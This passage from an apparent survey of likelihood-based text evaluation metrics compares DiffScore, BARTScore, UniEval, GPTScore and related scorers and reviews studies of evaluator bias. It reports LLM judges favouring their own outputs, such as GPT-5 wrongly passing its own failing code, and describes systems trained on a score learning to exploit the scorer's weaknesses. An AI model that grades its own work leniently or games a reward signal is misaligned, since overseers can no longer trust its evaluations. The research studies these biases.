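The correlation with coherence more than doubles between 10 and 90 per cent. The evidence for fluency is weaker, since its correlation is lowest at 10 per cent and almost flat from 40 to 80. At every share in the table, the score correlates more strongly with consistency ratings than with fluency ratings, so no setting isolates fluency. When Lai and colleagues fitted weights for the shares to human ratings, the correlation with coherence rose from 0.331 to 0.390, but those with fluency and consistency fell slightly.

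Another test is relevant to CoCo, which counts only key words. Hiding only content words gave nearly the same correlation with consistency ratings as hiding random words (0.402 against 0.406), but lower correlations with fluency and coherence ratings. Function words such as "the" and "of" therefore seem to add little information about facts. Hiding only names and similar expressions reduced the correlation with consistency to 0.267, so names alone aren't enough to judge it.

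### Fluent but irrelevant, relevant but garbled

To test whether PMI separates the two qualities, Lai and colleagues made two kinds of bad summary from SummEval. For the fluent but irrelevant ones, they gave each article a good summary of a different article. For the disfluent but relevant ones, they damaged the article's own summary by swapping and repeating words, changing prepositions and deleting small pieces. One result begins "V. must Stiviano pay back $2.6 million on gift". They then scored everything with both DiffScore and BARTScore:

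| Scorer | Summary | With source | Without source | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffScore | Original | −1.53 | −3.41 | +1.88 |
| DiffScore | Fluent, irrelevant | −3.30 | −3.42 | +0.11 |
| DiffScore | Disfluent, relevant | −2.84 | −4.61 | +1.77 |
| BARTScore | Original | −1.36 | −3.97 | +2.61 |
| BARTScore | Fluent, irrelevant | −4.23 | −3.97 | −0.26 |
| BARTScore | Disfluent, relevant | −3.01 | −5.28 | +2.27 |

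The score with the source falls for both irrelevant and garbled summaries, so it doesn't show which problem a summary has. The other two columns distinguish them, because PMI falls only for the irrelevant summary and the score without the source falls only for the garbled one.

But this also works for BARTScore. In Lai and colleagues' own table, BARTScore's PMI falls by 2.87 for irrelevant summaries and DiffScore's by 1.77, although they describe such diagnostic tools as "structurally unattainable" for left-to-right models. DiffScore has two smaller advantages. Its PMI varies less across irrelevant summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.28 against 0.61 for BARTScore, and bad grammar lowers it by 0.11, against 0.34 for BARTScore.

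The test is also easy for both scorers. A summary of a football match attached to an article about a lawsuit is off topic in nearly every word, whereas most unfaithful summaries are about the right article but get a detail wrong. The false sentence about the open bridge would count as relevant under this test. The results support PMI as a measure of relevance but don't show how well it detects factual errors.

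### How much of the gain comes from the method

DiffScore's model, LLaDA, is several years newer than BART and about 20 times as large as BART's 406 million parameters. The comparison without fine-tuning used GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, as the left-to-right scorer. No left-to-right likelihood scorer of LLaDA's size was tested, so the experiments can't separate the effect of masking from that of a bigger and better-trained model. Size alone may not explain the gain, since in the ContrastScore experiments Llama 1B did as well as Llama 8B on SummEval and only slightly worse on translation with references.

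A second diffusion model, Dream, gives mixed evidence. Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores were close to random, with a correlation of at most 0.077 for any quality on SummEval. After fine-tuning, it was about as good as BARTScore. Lai and colleagues take this as proof that the method works with any model. The results also show that the method needs either a suitable model or further training, and that even after training, a large diffusion model may only match a much smaller BART.

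How much DiffScore reduces positional bias compared with BARTScore depends on the measure. Lai and colleagues formally define positional bias as the standard deviation of token scores at each position divided by the average score, and by that definition the two are nearly equal, at 0.174 for DiffScore and 0.181 for BARTScore. The 2.4-fold reduction they report uses the standard deviation alone. They also scored 200 pairs of sentences that state the same fact in opposite orders, such as "Daphne Barrington authored 'Shattered Light'" and its passive version. The rank correlation between scores for the two orders was 0.471 for DiffScore and 0.267 for BARTScore, so word order affected DiffScore less, but still substantially.

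The published correlations also vary by more than some of the gains. For what appears to be the same default setting without fine-tuning, correlations with SummEval's coherence ratings range from 0.399 to 0.470 across the paper's tables, while DiffScore leads BARTScore by 0.025 in summarisation. DiffScore takes 0.88 seconds per summary on a data-centre graphics card, 88 times as long as BARTScore. With five repetitions, it takes 0.24 seconds and keeps about 95 per cent of the average correlation.

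## Bias towards text like the scorer's own

A language model generates text by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, and a likelihood scorer uses the same probabilities to grade text. The score therefore partly measures how closely a candidate resembles the text the scorer would generate.

Suppose "The pool will close" and "The pool will shut" are equally good. Model A writes "close" 80 per cent of the time and "shut" 20 per cent, and model B does the opposite. Model C always writes "close". The average log-probability of the last word is then:

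| Writer | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −1.33 |
| B | −1.33 | −0.50 |
| C | −0.22 | −1.61 |

A and B each score their own text above the other's, although neither's text is better. But A gives C's text the highest score, because C always uses "close", the word A is most likely to use. So a scorer can favour likely wording whoever wrote it, and may give its own model's text a high score simply because that text is likely. A's ranking could also match real quality, if readers found "close" more natural. The resemblance to A's own text would then be a coincidence.

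For a writer q and a scorer p, the average score has two parts:

average log-likelihood = −H(q) − D(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the writer's text, a measure of its variety. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer's distribution is from the scorer's. B's score of −1.33 under A is the sum of −0.50 from entropy and −0.83 from divergence, while C loses only 0.22, all from divergence. A system can raise its score by becoming more predictable or more like the scorer, and the quality of its text matters only to the extent that the scorer's distribution favors good text.

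### GPT-2, BART and T5 as writers and scorers

He et al. tested this by fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and having each continue the same kind of prompts, sampling every token from the 50 most probable. They then scored the continuations with the original GPT-2 models and with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another family. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

| Writer | Scored by GPT-2 small | Scored by GPT-2 medium | Scored by GPT-2 large | Scored by OPT-2.7b |
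|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21.08 | 23.20 | 22.87 | 24.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24.35 | 17.48 | 18.56 | 19.08 |
| GPT-2 large | 24.36 | 19.06 | 15.04 | 17.20 |

Researchers usually expect larger models to write better, and OPT's scores follow that order. But GPT-2 small ranks the text from its own fine-tuned version first and the large model's text last, and GPT-2 medium also ranks its own version's text first. GPT-2 large does the same, but this is harder to interpret because OPT also ranks the large model's text first. GPT-2 large puts that text 3.5 points ahead of the medium model's, and OPT puts it 1.9 points ahead, so about half of the lead may be peculiar to GPT-2 large. Nobody rated the continuations, so the true order of quality is assumed.

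He and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BART and two of T5 on CNN/DailyMail, then used all four both to write summaries and to score them. The first four columns of scores below give the average log-probability of each model's summaries given the article. The last column uses a BART scorer with extra training on paraphrases, and gives it a reference summary instead of the article. Scores closer to 0 are better.

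| Writer | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base | Scored by BART with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 | −3.790 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 | −3.762 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 | −3.847 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 | −3.786 |

Every model gave its own summaries the highest score. He et al. conclude that the bias extends to other sizes of the same model, but that effect is much weaker than the bias towards a model's own summaries. BART-base scored its own summaries 0.091 above BART-large's, but it scored BART-large's only 0.006 above T5-small's. T5-small even scored BART-base's summaries slightly above T5-base's.

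With a reference, the BART scorer still ranked BART-large first, but it ranked T5-base above BART-base. Ranking the four models by how well they predict human-written summaries gives the same order, so this ranking could reflect quality. The reference may not be the only cause of the change, though, because the scorer in the last column was also trained differently.

### Twenty scorers and two complications

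Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, ran a larger version of this test with 20 scorers built on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and a model from Cohere. They had models from the same families summarise 500 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. Scorers tended to give higher scores to summaries by their own model, especially when the size and fine-tuning also matched. The pattern was much clearer when the scorers were given the article than when they were given a reference summary. Liu and colleagues rescaled each scorer's results so that the summariser it scored highest got 1 and the one it scored lowest got 0, which shows the order but hides how large the differences were.

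A scorer can be biased towards a system from a different model family if both learned from the same examples. T5 scorers fine-tuned on XSUM gave higher scores to summaries by a BART model fine-tuned on XSUM than to those by T5 without fine-tuning, even for CNN/DailyMail articles.

Length is the other complication, because most BART- and GPT-based scorers gave longer summaries higher scores when given the article, and BART without fine-tuning produced some of the longest. This model tends to reproduce its input, so copying may partly explain its high scores.

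Human ratings help check whether quality explains the preferences. In SummEval, experts rated BART's and T5's summaries almost equally, with averages of 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. BART's summaries did better with BART- and GPT-based scorers, and T5's did better with some T5-based ones. Quality can't explain both preferences. But this check covered summaries of only 100 articles, and Liu and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

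### Measuring the preference for likely wording

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured whether a model overrates likely text, whoever wrote it. They put the model's ratings and the human ratings on the same scale, subtracted one from the other, and checked whether the difference rises with likelihood:

BiasScore = Spearman correlation between log p(candidate | source) and (model's rating − human rating)

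A BiasScore of 0 means no bias, and a positive score means the model overrates likely text. The models tested gave ratings in response to a prompt, so likelihood could affect their ratings only indirectly. For sentences generated from data, the BiasScore was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For corrections of grammatical errors, it was 0.43 and 0.21. OpenAI didn't provide the likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both models.

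For sentences generated from data, the bias was stronger in ratings of relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than in ratings of fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense because people also tend to find likely wording fluent, but a very likely sentence can still leave out half of the data.

The measure uses the total log-likelihood, which is higher for short texts, so a judge that overrates short texts would also appear to overrate likely ones. Random errors in the human ratings can also make the measure positive. If likely texts are somewhat better, a judge that rated quality perfectly would score them higher than noisy human raters do on the same scale.

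A scorer that uses only likelihood is bound to do badly on this measure, because its rating is the likelihood. If its scores and the human ratings have the same spread and a correlation of r, the correlation between likelihood and the difference between the two ratings is √((1 − r)/2). For r = 0.4, a respectable result on SummEval, that is 0.55. It approaches 0 only as r approaches 1.

### Does likelihood explain the preferences of judges?

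Models that give verdicts in words also tend to favour their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared such verdicts with human choices between two chatbot responses. GPT-4's verdict matched the human choice 94.5 per cent of the time when people preferred GPT-4's response, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

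To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues examined six open models whose perplexities they could calculate. Four favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six were about as likely to choose another model's response as their own. This suggests that these four preferred familiar wording, whether or not it was their own, but the analysis left out GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias.

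Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the effect of shared family from response quality by comparing different judges on the same responses. They counted how often responses from each of four model families won under a judge from the same family and under judges from the other three. On average, responses won 6.7 percentage points more often under the same-family judge. Comparing how often a judge chose its own family's responses with how often it chose those of other families would have given a gap of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, mainly because Qwen's responses were better. Comparing judges on the same responses gave a gap of 7.6 points for both.

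Same-family responses were also easier for the judges to predict, with a typical token probability of about 0.50, against 0.25 for other responses. When Awuni and colleagues added likelihood to their statistical model, the effect of family shrank by 61 per cent. The remaining effect was still significant, but they calculated likelihood from only the first 400 characters of each response, and using longer excerpts might have explained more of it.

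Computer code allows a stricter test, because running a program shows whether it works. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked language models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. When its own programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that they had passed in 38 per cent of cases, compared with only about 2 per cent for programs by unrelated models. Part of the difference arises because strong models make errors that are harder to spot. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was at least five times as likely to make this mistake about its own program as about the other model's.

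Pombal and colleagues then looked only at the quarter of outputs that were easiest for each judge to predict. Across nine open models, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code as in code from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for following simple instructions, so likelihood may explain the preference in those tasks but not in code. A judge's ability to recognise its own work may matter more in code, where the ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges identified as their own and 0.72 for programs they had written but did not identify as theirs.

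Some apparent self-preference is only uncertainty, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced each judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often voted for that one too. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, such uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average.

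*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models each select 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then judged one another's selections. Each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern, but after correcting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no overall preference for their own. This would be expected if self-preference comes from wording, although the shared list removed all differences in style, not just differences in likelihood.

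Likelihood does not explain all of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge choosing between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in log-perplexity and the judge's preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favoured English over Chinese.

### Choosing outputs by their score

The bias becomes more serious when developers use a score to choose a system's output. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that any metric that needs no reference is a generation model. A translation system scores possible translations of a source and searches for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores pairs of source and translation, so adding a search turns it into a translation system. By definition,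 no translation can score higher on the metric than that system's best output. The metric therefore gives a lower score to a different translation from a person or a better system, even if that translation is an improvement.

They tested this with the reference-free version of Prism. They searched for the translations to which Prism's own model gives the highest probability, and these got the highest Prism scores in every language pair they tested. But the same translations got only average scores from BLEURT, which compares translations with a human reference. In one example, a German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover also means "tomcat", and Prism's model produced "he has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, higher than the correct human translation, which scored −1.6. For German to English, only one of the competing systems had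 a lower average Prism score than the human translations.

Deutsch and colleagues also used Prism's own translations in place of human references and measured how similar each system's output was to them. These similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with the systems' ordinary Prism scores. So ranking systems by Prism without a reference is much like ranking them by their similarity to Prism's translations.

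That correlation doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, because good translations of the same sentence resemble each other. In 2021, Agrawal and colleagues tested more directly whether Prism ranked systems higher than people did when the systems' output was similar to Prism's own, and found no such pattern. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it didn't distort that particular ranking. Their argument is strongest for systems that search for a high score or already translate better than the scorer, and weaker for other systems.

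Selecting outputs by likelihood can still be useful if another score measures how well each output matches its source, as the speech recogniser's own score did in experiments by Salazar and colleagues.

### Training a system to score well

Training on the score goes further than selection, because it changes what the system writes. If the only reward is log p(candidate | source), the best strategy is to produce the scorer's single most probable output every time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original system. With q₀ as the original system, p as the scorer and β as the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

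q(candidate) ∝ q₀(candidate) × p(candidate)^(1/β)

Suppose a system writes "shut" 60 per cent of the time and "close" 40 per cent, and is then trained with a reward from model A, which prefers "close". With a penalty of β = 1, training would raise the share of "close" to 73 per cent. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, the share would rise to more than 99 per cent. The system's score would rise in both cases, although the two words are equally good.

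With longer texts, a model trained to raise the score can also learn to exploit the scorer's known weaknesses, such as BARTScore's high scores for summaries that repeat a phrase many times. A rise in the score used for training is therefore poor evidence of improvement, and developers need a separate measure to detect such failures.

### Remedies

He and colleagues advise against using the same pretrained model to generate and score text, and against using a scorer from one model family to compare that family's systems with others. A scorer from an unrelated family avoids the most obvious bias, but it may have been trained on the same data as one of the systems, as in the XSUM example. It also still gives higher scores to likely wording. Pombal and colleagues point out that most current models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on other models'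 output.

With human references, the score no longer depends only on the scorer's own tendencies, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend spending money on references instead of on reference-free metrics. References remove only part of the bias if the model still scores the candidate's wording. Scoring the reference given the candidate avoids this, since a person wrote the words being scored, but it is poor at detecting bad grammar. For qualities that don't depend on a reference, such as fluency, Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting perplexity as a description of the text without treating a lower value as the goal.

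Using several scorers can cancel opposite preferences. In the pool example, averaging the scores of A and B gives all three writers exactly −0.92. But if both scorers preferred "close", averaging would not remove that preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In experiments by Awuni and colleagues, changing the mix of families on the panel changed 18.5 per cent of the outcomes.

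Other corrections directly target the preference for likely wording. Wang and colleagues report that ContrastScore, which subtracts a weaker model's probabilities, reduces likelihood bias, but its two models come from the same family. Ohi and colleagues put eight strongly biased examples in the judge's prompt, along with their human ratings. For sentences generated from data, this lowered Llama's BiasScore from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. The method requires human ratings and a judge that can follow examples, so it can't correct a scorer like BARTScore.

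Hiding the writers' names has uncertain benefits even for judges. Chae and colleagues found that labelling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7, regardless of who made it. But in a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing the writers' identities reduced self-preference by about 8 per cent. A likelihood scorer receives no names unless they are in the text, so hiding them would leave its bias unchanged.

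## Why one general scorer struggles with task-specific quality

A single scorer that could grade summaries, translations, restaurant descriptions and chatbot replies would save researchers from building a metric for each. The argument that a pretrained model can be that scorer has three premises:

1. Pretraining on large amounts of writing teaches a model what good text looks like.
2. Every quality that a task demands shows up as a probability under some condition, such as the probability of the text given its source.
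3. One model and one condition can serve all tasks.

Yuan and colleagues argued for something close to a general scorer. They tested BARTScore on seven qualities and expected that a better summarisation system built on BART could also serve as a better metric. But they chose a scoring direction to suit each dataset, so a user who wants one score for every task has to assume more than they did.

### Usual text and good text

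During pretraining, a model learns to predict its training text, good or bad, so it learns which text is typical. In English news, typical text is mostly good because editors have checked it. The model's scores should track quality less closely for kinds of writing it rarely saw. In speech recognition, for instance, a small BERT trained only on text from the target domain beat a larger general model.

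Code comments in languages other than English are a harsher test. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a comment from each of 500 program files per language, in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese, and had five code models fill the gaps. Experts, including at least one native-level speaker of each language, labelled all 12,500 results correct, partially correct or incorrect. One model, CodeGemma, got 406 of its 500 English comments right but only 55 of its Chinese ones. Yet scores from metrics that compare embeddings, such as BERTScore, were only slightly lower for the other languages than for English.

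Katzy and colleagues also included a control that most metric tests lack: strings of random tokens, drawn either from the models' whole vocabulary or from the code around the comment. Any usable metric should score these strings below nearly every real comment. Metrics that count shared words mostly scored them near zero, but for BARTScore and the embedding metrics, the scores of random strings and real comments overlapped considerably. Strings from the surrounding code were harder to tell from real comments than strings from the whole vocabulary. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on whether the right words are present, even if their order makes no sense.

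BART learned mostly from English, which may explain its trouble grading Greek. Katzy and colleagues repeated the test with 34 encoder-decoder models, including multilingual ones, ones trained on code and ones trained on a single language. Neither training on code nor training on a single language helped consistently. Some models separated noise from comments almost perfectly, while others did no better than guessing. In all five languages, these scorers agreed with the human labels less well on average than BERTScore did with a similar range of models.

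Another approach is to use a larger model. *T5Score* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) builds a likelihood metric like BARTScore on the multilingual model mT5, in sizes from 580 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better, but the gains shrank with each step. Without training on human ratings, the metric's average correlation with human judgments of translations from 2020 rose from 0.313 for the smallest model to 0.327 and 0.333 for the next two, and by only another 0.003 for the largest.

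### Compressing, rewriting and adding

Even a perfect model of good text would need information about how a particular text should relate to its source. A summary should omit most of its source, a translation should preserve all of it, and a chatbot's reply should add something new to the conversation. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan et al., 2021) divides generation tasks along these lines, using "transduction" to mean rewriting.

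They measure all three kinds of task with one basic quantity. For each token in one text, a model estimates how far a second text supports it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call these estimates the alignment of the first text with the second. What changes between tasks is which texts they align and how they combine the estimates:

| Task | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article | Consistency | Mean alignment of the summary with the article |
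| Summarising an article | Relevance | Consistency × mean alignment of a reference with the summary |
| Rewriting in another style | Preservation of content | Harmonic mean of output-to-input and input-to-output alignment |
| Replying in a conversation | Engagingness | Sum of the reply's alignment with the conversation and background facts |

The experiments support the division, though more strongly for some tasks than for others. In rewriting, using both directions gave a Pearson correlation of 0.522 with human ratings, compared with 0.499 and 0.508 for the single directions. For relevance in summaries, the product reached 0.520, while its two factors alone reached 0.438 and 0.471. The difference was much larger in conversation: on PersonaChat, a set of dialogues between speakers with short invented biographies, summing the alignment gave a correlation of 0.500 with ratings of how interesting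 a reply was, compared with 0.150 for averaging it.

Some of that last gain comes from length. Deng and colleagues found that counting a reply's tokens did far better on PersonaChat than earlier metrics. Their sum equals this count when every token has an alignment of 1. Their metrics did better than length alone, so alignment still adds something, but raters of these dialogues evidently preferred replies with more content.

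Likelihood has no equivalent of that sum, because adding log-probabilities favours short replies and averaging them favours predictable ones. For example, "I don't know", which Deng and colleagues cite as a dull reply, is a fairly likely answer to almost any question.

A general scorer might measure a task-specific quality if it were given a different condition. For example, one could score how interesting a reply is by measuring how likely the next speaker is to write "That's interesting!" after it. This may well work, but somebody has to understand the task to think of it. If any condition is allowed, the second premise is hard to refute, but most of the knowledge about the task goes into choosing the condition.

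A scorer can still perform poorly when its condition contains the relevant information. A comment is correct only if it fits the code, so Katzy and colleagues gave the scorers the whole file, with the comment in its place. BARTScore's agreement with the human labels dropped substantially for every model, sometimes to the level of guessing. Some files were longer than BART's input limit, which may explain part of the drop. BERTScore's agreement rose for some models and fell for others, with an average change of about zero.

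Deng and colleagues also don't provide a single scorer. They use the concept of alignment for all their tasks, but the formula differs between tasks, and they trained separate alignment models for different datasets. For summaries, they used one model to compare the summary with the article and another to compare the reference with the summary.

### One restaurant, three descriptions

An invented example shows what happens when one scoring direction is used for several purposes. A database lists Marlow's as a Thai restaurant with low prices and a riverside location. A person wrote the reference "Marlow's serves cheap Thai food by the river", and three systems produced the descriptions in the table.

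Suppose that BART gives every word supported by the other text a probability of 0.6. The word "costly" gets 0.003 given the reference. When BART scores the reference instead, "cheap", "by" and "river" get 0.05 each if the description leaves them out, and "cheap" gets 0.01 if the description says "costly". The average log-probabilities are then:

| Description | Reference → description | Description → reference | Average of the two |
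|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow's is a cheap Thai restaurant by the river (complete) | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Marlow's is a Thai restaurant (incomplete) | −0.51 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
| Marlow's is a costly Thai restaurant by the river (wrong) | −1.10 | −1.02 | −1.06 |

Scoring the description given the reference penalizes the false price but not the omissions, so the incomplete description ties with the complete one. Scoring the reference given the description penalizes both faults, but it ranks the incomplete description last because three missing words lower the score more than one contradicted word does. Averaging the two scores penalizes both faults about equally.

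The right ranking depends on what the description is for. A diner on a tight budget would rather read nothing about prices than something false. If the task is to summarise the entry in a few words, leaving out the river may not be a fault. If a chatbot is meant to interest a tourist, the best reply might mention the view at sunset, which isn't in the record, and scoring that reply given the reference would penalise the addition.

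The invented probabilities are all reasonable. The rankings differ because readers want different things from the same record, so a better model would not resolve the difference.

### Training that helps one task and hurts another

The four versions of BARTScore show the same conflict when researchers adapt the model instead of the direction. The first two rows below are averages over seven language pairs and three datasets. Rank19 is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and the other rows are correlations with human ratings.

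| Test | Plain BART | Trained on summaries | Then on paraphrases | Best version plus phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.331 | 0.337 |
| Data-to-text | 0.190 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Informativeness, Newsroom | 0.646 | 0.616 | 0.614 | 0.686 |
| Consistency, SummEval | 0.311 | 0.382 | 0.401 | 0.378 |
| Faithfulness, Rank19 | 0.684 | 0.836 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Faithfulness, QAGS-CNN | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.719 |

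Training BART on summaries also improved its grading of translations and of sentences generated from data. This is the best evidence here for a general scorer, since some of what BART learns from one task clearly carries over to others. But the same training lowered the scores on Newsroom, which consists of news summaries, so training on a similar task doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Training on paraphrases helped with translation and data-to-text, where the candidate and the reference should say the same thing. It lowered accuracy on Rank19 by almost five percentage points and also hurt results on QAGS-CNN, where a summary has to agree with its article but doesn't have to restate it. However, the paraphrase version did slightly better on SummEval's consistency ratings.

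The added phrases mostly made the scorer better at judging informativeness and worse at judging faithfulness. When Yuan and colleagues tested them one by one, almost all improved agreement with ratings of shared content, but only a few improved agreement with ratings of factual correctness. For fluency and coherence, the effect was hard to predict.

How much the added phrases help also depends on the comparison. Yuan and colleagues report gains in informativeness of up to 0.072 on Newsroom and 0.055 on SummEval over the paraphrase version. Compared with the best version without phrases, the gains are 0.040 and 0.012. In translation, the phrase "such as" raised the correlation for German to English from 0.205 to 0.238, and that pair accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement across seven language pairs.

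No single version is best for every task. The version trained only on summaries loses 0.014 on both translation and data-to-text, and the paraphrase version is worse at detecting false summaries.

### A question for each quality

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, reject the idea of a one-size-fits-all score but keep the idea of a single model. Their metric, UniEval, puts a question to a fine-tuned T5 model, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and calculates

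score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The probabilities are those of the model's answer, not of the summary's words. A different question gives a score for a different quality.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate scores with a summary about the footballer Harry Kane. The summary says that he "has been released from the awards ceremony" and "features in a new animation", apparently because the article calls him an animated young man. BARTScore's average over its two directions is −5.19, which doesn't show what is wrong. UniEval gives 0.92 for fluency (experts gave 1.00 on the same scale), 0.41 for consistency (experts 0.25), 0.28 for relevance (experts 0.33) and 0.04 for coherence (experts 0).

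To teach UniEval to judge summaries, Zhong and colleagues spoiled good ones according to set rules. For coherence, they replaced one sentence of a human summary with a sentence from a similar summary, and for relevance they replaced several. For consistency, they changed numbers and names or swapped words for their opposites. For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a short stretch of words. The model learned to answer "Yes" for the original and "No" for the spoiled version.

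They also trained versions on one quality at a time, which allows a direct test of whether one model can serve several purposes. These are the Spearman correlations on SummEval:

| Scorer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| UniEval, coherence only | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| UniEval, consistency only | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
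| UniEval, fluency only | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| UniEval, relevance only | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |
| UniEval, all four at once | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 |
| UniEval, one after another | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |

The version trained only on consistency scores consistency best but coherence poorly. The version trained on all four qualities at once has a lower correlation in every column than the version trained only on that column's quality. The last row shows a model trained on the qualities in sequence, with some examples of the earlier ones still mixed in. It nearly matches the four single-quality versions on average and beats two of them. So one model can grade several qualities of a summary if it has been trained to distinguish them and the user specifies which one to grade.

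UniEval needed 30,000 examples for each quality, plus about 185,000 from related tasks such as deciding whether one text implies another. Without the related tasks, its average correlation fell from 0.474 to 0.422. A new task may need new rules for creating flawed examples, and those rules may produce the wrong kinds of mistake, as Goyal and Durrett found with artificial factual errors.

### How far the specialists' skill extends

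Lai and colleagues tested DiffScore alongside several specialized metrics, including UniEval, AlignScore (which measures faithfulness), and G-Eval (which prompts GPT-4 for a rating).

| Test | BARTScore | UniEval | AlignScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, SummEval | 0.441 | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.321 |
| Coherence, Newsroom | 0.666 | 0.510 | 0.489 | 0.409 |
| Coverage, REALSumm | 0.460 | 0.133 | 0.021 | 0.451 |
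| Faithfulness, Rank19 | 0.796 | 0.729 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
| Translation | 0.342 | 0.254 | 0.193 | 0.306 |
| Data-to-text | 0.240 | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.245 |

UniEval is far ahead of BARTScore on coherence in SummEval, whose articles come from the same news collection as UniEval's training examples, but it falls behind BARTScore on coherence in Newsroom. AlignScore shows the same pattern, with the best result on Rank19 and the worst on translation. A specialized scorer's advantage may therefore be limited to one kind of text as well as one quality.

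BARTScore has the highest average of these four scorers on the twelve summary measures that Lai and colleagues used, at 0.519, followed by G-Eval at 0.460 and UniEval at 0.446. Four of the twelve measures come from Newsroom, where BARTScore does especially well. Without them the averages are 0.462, 0.449 and 0.437, so its lead is small. A general scorer is thus a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which quality will matter, but someone who does can often do better with a specialist scorer, after first testing it on similar text.

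### Stating the criterion in the prompt

Specialist training might be unnecessary if the user could simply describe the quality. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, keep the candidate's likelihood as the score but place a description of the task and the quality before it:

GPTScore = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, task, criterion, source)

Here h is the candidate, and all the weights wₜ are equal. To grade fluency, for example, the prompt is a request for "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the article, and the model scores the candidate as the continuation. Fu and colleagues wrote similar prompts for qualities ranging from factuality to whether a chatbot has a likeable personality. They tested 19 models on 37 datasets and found that stating the task and the quality could make the scores more reliable. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped further.

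The only task knowledge this method requires is a sentence or two that anyone can write. But there is a limit to what the sentence can do. If a model treated the instruction as the information that the summary is fluent, Bayes' rule would give

log p(h | source, fluent) = log p(h | source) + log p(fluent | h, source) − log p(fluent | source)

The last term is the same for every candidate with the same source, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking depends on the ordinary likelihood plus a term for the stated quality, and the ordinary likelihood can easily vary more than the quality term.

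Suppose a fluent summary with unusual words has a log-likelihood of −40, and a clumsy one of equal length, made of common words, has −35. If the model gives the first a 0.95 probability of being fluent and the second 0.05, adding the logs of these probabilities gives totals of −40.05 and −38.00, without the constant, so the clumsy summary still scores higher. A yes-or-no question like UniEval's uses only the fluency term, so it would score the fluent summary far higher.

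Real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so this argument is only a guide to how GPTScore behaves. Lai and colleagues found that the average correlation of DiffScore without fine-tuning varied by only 0.010 across seven prompts. That fits the argument, although the prompts may have differed more in wording than in the quality they described.

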